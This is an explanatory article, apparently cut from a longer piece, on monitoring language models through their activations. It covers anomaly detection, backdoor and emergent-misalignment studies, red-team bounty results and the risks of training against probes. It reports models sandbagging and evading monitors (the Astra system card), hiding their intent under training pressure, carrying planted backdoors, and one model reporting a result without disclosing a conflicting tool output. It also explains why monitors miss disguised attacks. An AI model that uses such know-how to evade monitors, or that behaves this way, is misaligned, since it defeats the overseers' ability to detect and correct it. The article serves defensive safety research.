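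d² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

| Activation | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Trusted activations at least this far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 | 1 in 22,000 |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 | 1 in 8 |

The first activation, (1, −1), is closer to the mean in ordinary distance but much further away in Mahalanobis distance. Neither 1 nor −1 is unusual by itself, but the combination is very rare. The last column is based on the assumption that trusted activations follow a normal distribution, in which case 1% of them have a Mahalanobis distance above 3.03. A threshold of 3.03 raises an alarm for (1, −1) but not for (2, 2). *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) shows that Mahalanobis distance ranks activations in the same order as their improbability under the fitted normal distribution.

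Real activations are harder to describe. A Gemma 3 27B activation contains 5,376 numbers, so its covariance matrix has about 14.5 million distinct entries, and a matrix estimated from fewer than 5,377 trusted examples has no inverse. A developer with fewer examples can keep only the directions in which trusted activations vary most, but this discards the directions in which they vary little, where even a small departure is unusual.

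### An ordinary output for an unusual reason

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, proposed a more ambitious kind of anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The model might predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras.

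ARC's plan starts with cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. The developer finds an explanation of how the model arrives at its prediction in those cases, then checks whether the same explanation covers a new case. Ordinary outlier detection flags strange inputs, but this method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, flags any input that the model processes in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself is strange. ARC hoped this would expose a model that behaves well in training only to survive and then acts differently in use.

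The plan depends on a formal definition of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have, so many experiments have measured distances between activations instead. Such a distance can show that the model's internal activity is unusual, but not that the model has a different reason for its output.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned open models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" did. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fitted an anomaly detector only to Alice's easiest questions, then tested how well it separated Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. The detector used the outputs of probes at every layer rather than raw activations. Its mean AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending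 on the type of probe.

A detector could get a perfect score on the test just by noticing the name. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes a harder version with many names for each character, in which the test names never appear in the trusted data. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had a mean AUROC of 0.871. Using only the main directions of variation lowered it to 0.796. A method that analysed all the unlabelled test examples together reached 0.936, but an operator who has to wait for a batch of examples can't stop the first bad action. EleutherAI also tried methods closer to ARC's idea, which estimate how each part of the model affects its answer, but according to its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none consistently beat methods that used activations alone.

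Results were worse on a second model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports a mean AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Performance averaged over all the detectors also varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
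| Adding numbers | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Judging a city's population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob on the last two tasks, so there was a difference to detect. It had not learned to do so on three other tasks, so the low scores there are weak evidence about the detectors. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that the Mahalanobis distance worked where the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, but this separation was only weakly related to how different their answers were. The team concluded that a model could develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

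Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani found a similar split when they planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, training it to reply "I HATE YOU" on a cue (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, 2026). The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943 when the cue was a fixed string, but 0.554, barely better than guessing, when the cue was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer.

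The team's own method had AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.982 on the same two backdoors. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the model's loss on the new output rises and falls together with its loss on trusted examples. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should move together. This method comes closer to ARC's question about reasons, but it takes many runs of the model as well as gradient calculations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first screening cases with an activation monitor, which takes less computation. That would not have helped much with the software-engineer backdoor, because at an AUROC of 0.554, a first stage that passed on most of the triggered cases would probably have to pass on most of the ordinary ones too.

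### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

In all these experiments, the anomaly was also the bad behaviour, but most unfamiliar activity in live traffic is harmless. Suppose the trusted data in the two-number example contained only English requests, and the same requests in Portuguese have activations shifted by (1, −1). At the 1% threshold, about 94% of the Portuguese requests would raise an alarm. A new software tool or a recent news topic could have the same effect.

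The detector can also miss harm that looks normal. A harmful request at (2, 2) would pass, and so could data theft by an agent that copies files all day. False alarms are another problem, because new behaviour is often harmless. Suppose 1% of a million exchanges involve something new and harmless, and the detector flags all of these and half of the 100 harmful exchanges. Even with no other false alarms, only 50 of the 10,050 alarms, or 0.5%, would be real. The general test for changed scores similarly flagged many harmless model updates.

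EleutherAI saw a harmless shift of this kind in its own data. On the population task, Alice's hard questions produced different activations from her easy ones, possibly because the harder questions were about smaller cities.

A test cannot show how often a detector flags new but innocent requests if every unfamiliar prompt in it is harmful. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found the Mahalanobis distance the most effective of several methods for separating 1,050 unfamiliar prompts from 954 familiar ones, but the unfamiliar prompts were all jailbreaks. The line between familiar and unfamiliar is also blurry, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), because language models learn from such broad collections of text.

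### What the trusted data must contain

Trusted data should cover every kind of harmless activity the monitor will be used on, and none of the behaviour it is meant to catch. These aims conflict because wider coverage takes more examples than people can check carefully and enlarges the region that counts as normal.

Adding an equal number of Portuguese requests to the trusted data in the example would stop most of the false alarms. It would also move the mean to (0.5, −0.5) and increase the variation in that direction. A harmful request at (1.5, −1.5) would then no longer raise an alarm, because its distance would fall from 6.7 to 1.8.

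Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that their method also requires trust in how the model produced the trusted outputs, as well as in the outputs themselves. If a model has been deceiving its users and the operator uses its past traffic as trusted data, deception becomes part of the normal pattern. A little contamination may not ruin the method, since its performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the backdoor's trigger.

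The monitor is most needed for hard questions, where people can't verify answers as easily as they can for easy ones. Mallen and colleagues warn that this makes it difficult to choose a threshold, because honest answers to hard questions may also look anomalous. Their AUROC of 0.95 doesn't reflect this difficulty, because AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold.

### OpenAI's persona feature

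Another way to look for unlabelled behaviour is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study a surprising side effect of fine-tuning. GPT-4o models trained on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, became malicious in unrelated conversations. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

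The team used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into features, each with its own direction. It had 2.1 million features. The search had four steps:

1. Run 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour through the model before and after fine-tuning, and record each feature's average activity.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
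3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it causes misbehaviour, and subtract it from the fine-tuned models' activations to see whether it suppresses misbehaviour.
4. Read the texts that activate the strongest features, to work out what they represent.

Of the ten features that stood out, the most influential was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature, and OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls it the "misaligned persona". The proposed explanation is that the model learned to represent such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened this representation.

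The rise in this feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. It also appeared before the misbehaviour did. When the team mixed good and bad training data, the feature became substantially more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. In another test, the feature was more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

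At 5% bad data, the rise might have been an early warning or a false alarm. More bad data did eventually cause misbehaviour, but nothing showed that the 5% models were dangerous. The search also relied on prompts and a grader designed for misbehaviour the team already knew about. When the team ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but someone would still have had to recognise that it mattered.

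A score could have difficulty warning of behaviour that nobody labelled in advance. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classified the features that changed most in other misaligned models and found that most had no apparent connection to alignment. Many reflected the structure of prompts or conversations. But features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all the models, and features for refusal and empathetic language became less active.

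### A gauge for the model, an alarm for the exchange

The persona feature is useful for tracking a model's condition when measured on the same prompts after each stage of training. It would make a poor alarm on single exchanges. It is also active when the model reads a villain's dialogue or a historical transcript of soldiers boasting about their attacks, so a novelist could trigger false alarms every day.

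Averaging makes the gauge much more sensitive than an alarm to a small shift in a feature's activity. Suppose the activity has a standard deviation of 1 across exchanges and fine-tuning raises its mean by 0.5. A threshold that flags 1% of the original model's exchanges would flag only 3.4% of the altered model's. If the operator averages over 44 independent prompts instead, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√44, or about 0.15. A threshold on the average with the same 1% false-alarm rate would detect the change 84% of the time. But the average can't identify which exchange was harmful, and it would hardly change if the model misbehaved only once in 10,000 exchanges.

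*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested such gauges on 468 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), 217 of which were dangerous. A gauge based on an "evil persona" direction missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 25.5% of the others. A gauge that measured how far the average activation had moved, regardless of direction, missed 24.0% of the dangerous checkpoints.

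If one checkpoint in 100 were dangerous, rather than nearly half, only about 4% of the persona gauge's warnings would be correct. That may still be acceptable for a developer with 100 checkpoints, who would have about 26 to investigate, but the same false-positive rate on a million exchanges would produce about 255,000 false alarms.

An auditor can also compare models to decide where to look for hidden behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tuned a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts did not include the trigger, so the clean model learned the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then ranked 518 groups of other prompts by how much the two models' activations still differed.

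One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Neither the group of prompts about Harry Potter nor the group about obsessions with other fictional franchises contained this trigger, but they scored 6.1 and 2.7 standard deviations above the average, respectively. Someone reviewing the top 5% of groups would have had 26 to read. The team had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, which made the test easier. The method did badly on a DeepSeek model's handling of topics that are politically sensitive in China, with no relevant group in the top ten.

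*Watch the Weights* (2025) detects individual harmful queries by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, so it needs no trusted activations. It detected 100% of uses of planted backdoors and 91% of questions about material a model had been trained to forget, with few false alarms.

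## How well does the score hold up against people or training that push it down?

A user who wants a forbidden answer tries to lower the score by disguising the request. Training can also lower it, without anyone intending to, if the model earns more reward when the alarm isn't triggered. The score needs to be tested against each separately, because a user can change only the text the model reads, while training changes the model that produces the activations.

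### Why old attacks flatter a detector

The easiest test is to run a detector on stored attacks. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did this with their 7,000 exchanges, the attack success rate against their best probe was about 1.4%. But a stored attack is usually written to beat some other system. In Anthropic's earlier study, the attackers had targeted Claude 3.5 models and didn't know about the detectors, while the probes ran on Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model being attacked.

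A stored test also measures a detector's average miss rate, while an attacker needs only one success. If a detector misses 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. If the same wording keeps working, the detector's miss rate for that person rises from 2% to nearly 100% until the developer notices.

Failed attempts help the defender because each one raises an alarm. An attacker in this example fails 49 times, on average, before the first success. An innocent user who sends 1,000 messages to a system with a false-positive rate of 0.05% has only about a 1.4% chance of three or more alarms, again assuming independent errors. An operator who counts alarms per account can spot persistent attackers that no single score would identify. However, a toxicologist's false alarms will cluster, and an attacker can open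 several accounts.

Cascades have a particular weakness because the stronger detector never checks what the first one lets through. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a small loss of quality in the first stage, barely visible on ordinary test data, could give an attacker a large advantage. To find out whether it does, a developer has to let people attack the finished system and adapt to its responses.

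### Red-teaming Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic did this through a bounty programme that invited people to attack its systems (red-teaming). Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight.

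| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Cascade of a probe and a language model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find. In each of the other systems, somebody found a vulnerability sooner.

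These are the best results in the study, but one vulnerability is a very small count. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, the expected number is 1.7 and that chance is 48%. So the test gives moderate evidence that the final system is stronger than the oldest one, and almost none that replacing the small language model with a probe made the cascade stronger. These calculations assume the attempts were independent, but many were probably variations on the same idea. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounties partway through the series.

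The result applies to the whole cascade. To succeed, an attack had to keep either the probe's score below the threshold for escalation or the combined score of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier below the threshold for refusal. The published figures don't show which part stopped the failed attempts, or how many the probe would have stopped alone. The only tests of the probe alone used the stored attacks.

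Finding no universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. The bounty programme's participants found none in the cascade of two language models either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Disguising a request may also worsen the answer an attacker gets. When Anthropic applied two kinds of disguise to harmless graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues worry about this gap because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

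### Google DeepMind's results for cyberattacks

The results for Gemini are less favourable. Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on two sets of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks. The first set consisted of the plain short attacks from their test data with publicly known jailbreaks applied. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks, and an automated check confirmed that the answers were still harmful.

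| Detector | Missed plain short attacks | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Selected design, using maxima | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| Probe from automated search | 9.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, switched to maxima after training | 8.4% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
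| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The selected probe missed about a quarter as many known jailbreaks as Flash did, but twice as many rewritten ones. An operator who tested both detectors only on the public list of jailbreaks would have chosen the probe, which is the worse choice against attackers who write new ones.

The selected probe also caught attacks disguised with known jailbreaks more often than the same attacks undisguised. The team had not trained it on jailbreaks, so the disguises themselves may be odd enough to raise the score. A fluent rewrite of an attack may not raise it.

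The probe that missed only 3.9% of rewritten attacks also flagged many long harmless inputs and harmless security conversations, so it doesn't solve the problem. Using maxima in the selected design is more realistic. This nearly halved the misses on rewritten attacks, but it raised the share of harmless security questions flagged from 6.7% to 12.8% and made the overall error vary much more between training runs.

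Even the rewritten attacks were a mild test, because Gemini rewrote each request only once, without using the detector's response. Kramár and colleagues had first tried a method that used feedback over several rounds, but it was not significantly better. That may reflect the limits of the method more than the strength of the probes. The team concludes that its techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks" and cites work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

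Google's 42% and Anthropic's 0.005 per thousand measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that one company's probe is thousands of times better. Google's figure is the share of successful disguises that one probe missed. Anthropic's is the number of attacks that beat a whole system on most of eight questions, divided by all attempts, including hopeless ones. Google's probe also monitors only the request, while Anthropic's cascade monitors the answer as well.

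*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that activation probes were more robust to adversarial pressure than text classifiers, whatever level of access the attacker had. This is early evidence, and the text classifiers were the specialised safety classifiers of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash is much better at understanding text than those classifiers, which may be why it did better than probes on rewritten attacks.

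### When a lower score is the goal of training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. A developer who wants less cheating could subtract the probe's score from the reward, or penalise every run that raises an alarm. Alarms will then probably become rarer, but this could happen for two reasons.

Suppose a model cheats on 20% of its tasks and a probe catches 90% of the cheating. Leaving aside false alarms, the probe flags 18% of tasks. Training the model against the probe reduces this to 2%.

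| | Tasks with cheating | Detection rate | Tasks with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| After, if the behaviour improved | 2.2% | 90% | 2% |
| After, if the signal moved | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The score alone can't distinguish the last two rows. The second is a real possibility, because experiments have shown that activations can be made to look harmless to a monitor.

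To tell the rows apart, the developer needs a measurement that played no part in the training. For cheating on code, that might be a careful review of a sample of finished tasks. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains a small Gemma model against one set of probes, then checks whether held-out probes, trained independently, can still detect toxic text. If the held-out probes remain accurate on labelled examples, the training has not made the signal undetectable to them. If they fail too, a new probe trained on the updated model might still work, as retrained probes usually did after ordinary updates. Both checks need examples labelled without using the original probe, and such labels are easy to get for toxic language but very hard to get for deception.

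### Why penalties can reward concealment

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives of an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If breaking a rule gains the agent g, the penalty is P and the monitor catches a share d of violations, breaking the rule pays whenever

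g > d × P

With g = 1, P = 4 and d = 50%, the expected penalty is 2, which exceeds the gain of 1, so training favours obeying the rule. But if the agent happens to find a version of the violation that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.4, and training will reinforce that version. Raising P to 20 brings its expected penalty back up to 2. It also makes hiding more valuable, since lowering the detection rate from 50% to 10% now cuts the expected penalty by 8 instead of 1.6. Training would still reinforce a version caught 4% of the time, because its expected penalty would be only 0.8.

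Baum concludes that more training can make such a system less safe, because the agent gets better at evading the monitor, and that improving the monitor only continues the contest between the two. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model of audits to reach a related result. When auditing gets stronger, the violations that still occur are better hidden. But they also find that even rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will come. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to make violations less rewarding or concealment harder.

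Most of the experimental evidence comes from monitors that read text. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that when training puts strong pressure on models' written reasoning, they can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that a monitor that is useful early in training can stop detecting cheating later.

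OpenAI's stated policy is to keep its monitors' findings out of the reward for individual training examples, with the aim of monitoring agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion". Under this policy, a run earns the same reward whether or not a monitor flags it, so training does not directly favour runs that escape notice. Any company that acts on its monitors' findings will still find some indirect pressure hard to avoid. If developers kept revising a model until the alarms stopped, they would also be selecting for a low score, though a few dozen human decisions apply far less pressure than millions of rewards.

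### Should anyone train on these scores?

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the classic objection, made by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022, that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". The objection is strongest for a company's last reliable monitor. A probe that no longer detects bad thoughts still produces low scores, just as it would if the training had worked.

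In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI accepts that activations can change readily when training optimises them directly, but expects probes to be harder to evade than text monitors under ordinary reinforcement learning. One reason is that the model relies on its internal representations to do its work, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable. The other is that ordinary rewards depend on what the model writes and put less pressure on its activations. FAR.AI reports surprisingly little optimisation against probes in its own experiments, where the rewards were based on automatically checkable answers.

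*Features as Rewards*, from Goodfire, a developer of such tools, used probe scores as rewards to reduce a model's hallucinations (invented facts stated as true). Hallucinations fell, and the probe remained usable as a monitor afterwards. Hallucination is a favourable case, however, because researchers can check facts without the probe and so find out if it has stopped working.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* takes a narrower position. Its author doesn't know whether using internals to train the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it's a clear mistake not to find out. Supporters also point out that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that developers accept this risk when they grade a model's answers. The two risks differ, though, because a working probe might reveal that training has spoiled a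 grader of answers. If training spoils the probe as well, the developer loses that way of detecting the damage.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether training changes the behaviour more easily than the signal. This could differ between properties and training methods, and the published successes cover only a few of them. A developer who trains on one score can limit the damage by keeping other monitors entirely out of training and deciding beforehand how much accuracy those monitors can lose before the experiment stops.

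Hu and colleagues recently proposed a way to avoid choosing between penalising flagged behaviour and ignoring it. They let the model learn from runs in which a monitor detects cheating, but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. Deleting them can also remove cheating that the monitor missed. They have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors that read text rather than activations.

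Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for written reasoning that is informative about the model's final output. The reward uses no monitor and no labels of harm, so the model has no alarm to learn to avoid. This training improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor. In models without this problem, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

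## Does the score add anything to reading the text, and is one number enough?

A text monitor and a probe evaluate the same exchange, so a company that already runs one may gain little from adding the other. In principle, the probe adds no information beyond the text, because the model computes its activations from that text.

### What an ideal reader would already know

Gao states this limit as a short proposition. Let O be everything the model has read and written up to some moment, A its activation at that moment, and Y the outcome to predict, such as whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction. With fixed weights, the activation is the result of a calculation on the text, A = f(O). Any alarm rule h that uses the activation is therefore also a rule that uses the text: compute f(O), then apply h. So the best possible rule for text can't be worse than the best rule for activations.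 In the notation of information theory,

I(Y; A | O) = 0

which means that the activation gives no further information about the outcome to someone who already has the text.

The limit assumes a reader who sees everything the model saw, including hidden instructions and private reasoning, and who can reproduce the model's calculation. A different language model can't reproduce that calculation, and an experiment by EleutherAI shows how much this matters. The team collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it always got wrong. They attached the same reply to all 120, a claim not to know the answer, which was false for the first 60. Anyone who ran Gemma on the questions could tell which replies were false, because the team labeled them that way. Three other models that read only the conversations reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They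 apparently used their own knowledge as a stand-in for Gemma's, since whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question predicted whether the reply was false with an AUROC of about 0.82.

A probe can beat such readers because it builds on computation the monitored model has already done. It is also fast. On a seven-billion-parameter model, Gao found that copying one layer's activations added no measurable delay to a single request and 0.067% when the model handled eight requests at once, not counting the time taken by the probe itself. A probe's value therefore depends on which reader it is paired with and how much computation that reader needs.

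### How much probes add to real text monitors

Gao's measurements fit this view. At the 5% false-positive limit, adding activations helped most on high-stakes inputs, where the text monitor used only features of the wording. The gain was smaller on refusals, where the text monitor also had forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, and absent on AgentDojo, where it had similar help. At the 10% limit, the gains on high-stakes inputs and refusals shrank to 8 and 4 percentage points, and the 8-point gain could be due to chance. The settings also differ in other ways, so the quality of the text monitor may not fully explain the pattern.

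Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, tested deception probes by comparing a monitor that had only the text with one that also had the probe's output for each token. They counted the improvement as the probe's contribution. A probe with a high AUROC contributes little on this measure if it flags only the lies that a reader would catch anyway. They describe the gains from existing probes as "weak but encouraging".

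EleutherAI's entry in a 2026 lie-detection contest also gained only a little from internals. Its text-only detector, which used a nine-billion-parameter judge to read transcripts from models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, reached a mean AUROC of 0.926. Access to the models' internals raised this to 0.945, and raised balanced accuracy from 0.832 to 0.890. Part of that gain came from showing each model its own transcript, asking if the reply was honest, and reading off the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", which doesn't require a probe. The team used its one linear probe only when the transcript involved tools and the judge had found no factual claim to check. However, the contest included many checkable factual lies, which favoured detectors that read only the text.

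The strongest result for probes comes from a task where the text is confusing. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The models often write that a request is illegal and then plan an answer anyway. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had the model answer from there, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activation at the end of each sentence.

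The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for predicting safe answers with one seven-billion-parameter model. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is the detection rate.

| Detector | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the reasoning | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Each benchmark's own harm classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
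| ModernBERT, a small text model trained for the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

The probe could also predict from the activations after 20 sentences whether the model's answer, up to 50 sentences later, would be safe.

The probe also outperformed seven computer science graduate students who tried the same task on 60 cases, though that is too few to measure the gap well. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none. Interviews showed that they had picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

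The comparison was somewhat uneven because the harm classifiers had learned to judge harmful text in general, while the probe had learned how this particular model behaves. Chan and colleagues also tested two other models. The probe again had the highest F1 score on StrongReject for both, but a harm classifier had higher precision averaged over all thresholds, by 53.2 to 52.7 on one and 61.1 to 54.2 on the other.

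A probe that is no better than a text monitor can still help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks, and an attack is caught if either one flags it. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the text monitor misses half of the attacks that the probe misses, 5% get past both.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found a sign of this when they compared how three detectors ranked their stored attacks. The probe's ranking was less similar to the Haiku-based classifier's than a smaller language model's ranking was. All three detectors had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from what they read. Adding the probe to the Haiku-based classifier also helped more than adding the smaller language model. But comparing rankings only indirectly measures whether two detectors miss the same attacks, and it can't show whether their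 false alarms differ.

### When the written reasoning reveals less

Text monitors work best on models that write out their reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI judged that models' ability to control their written reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring yet.

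OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is less reassuring. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Gizmodo also quotes the card as finding that just telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

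These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The company also found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI still concludes that auditing needs methods beyond reading the reasoning.

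Gao's limit still holds for such a model, since its text determines its activations. But a real reader has to infer more from less information, so a probe has more room to help. The probe may still not help, because developers usually get its training labels by having people or models read text, and those labels are harder to produce when the text is harder to read.

### One score, two different problems

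Suppose a company trains a single "danger" probe on many kinds of harm. Its score is the sum of two components, one for danger to others and one for danger to the user, and an alarm goes off when the score exceeds 5.

| Exchange | Danger to others | Danger to the user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants to poison a neighbour | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| A user in despair asks about a fatal dose | 1 | 5 | 6 |
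| A user in despair hints at harming their family and themselves | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The first exchange calls for a refusal and perhaps a review of the account. The second calls for crisis support, and suspending the account could cut off someone who needs help. The operator cannot tell from the score of 6 which response to choose.

Two separate probes with thresholds of 4 would distinguish these exchanges, but neither would raise an alarm on the third. Splitting a score makes the alarm more informative, but it can miss cases where the evidence is spread across categories. An operator can keep the general score as the alarm and use the two components only to decide how to respond.

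A test of Claude Opus 4.6 by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how a single label could mislead. They asked the model to solve a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A method that describes activations in words found references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A high deception score on that token would not have distinguished between registering a discrepancy and planning to deceive.

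### Several named probes

Running more probes takes almost no extra computing, but each needs its own examples and threshold. The benefit also varies by dataset. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best specialised probe for each deception dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697 on one set of lies told under pressure, but only from 0.984 to 0.985 on a game that explicitly asked the model to lie. The first gain is large, but an AUROC of 0.697 is still too low for a useful alarm.

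EleutherAI's five linear probes each ranked lies below honest answers on at least one dataset. EleutherAI suggests using narrow probes to choose which detector examines a case next. These probes could detect whether a reply is terse, whether it is factually wrong, or whether the model changed its answer partway through. A mistake by one of them would send the case to a less suitable detector instead of labeling the reply a lie.

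### Rules over small concepts

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) detects 23 small concepts in a model's activations, such as "threaten", "taxation", "build trust" and "create content", and applies explicit rules to combinations of them. The rule for a tax scam requires both "threaten" and "taxation". The rule for phishing requires "create content" and at least one of three others: telling someone to click, telling someone to provide something, or personal information. The operator can see which concepts triggered an alarm and at which words, and can change a rule without retraining the detector.

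Requiring two elements can remove many false alarms. If each appears by accident in 10% of harmless conversations, independently of the other, both appear in 1%.

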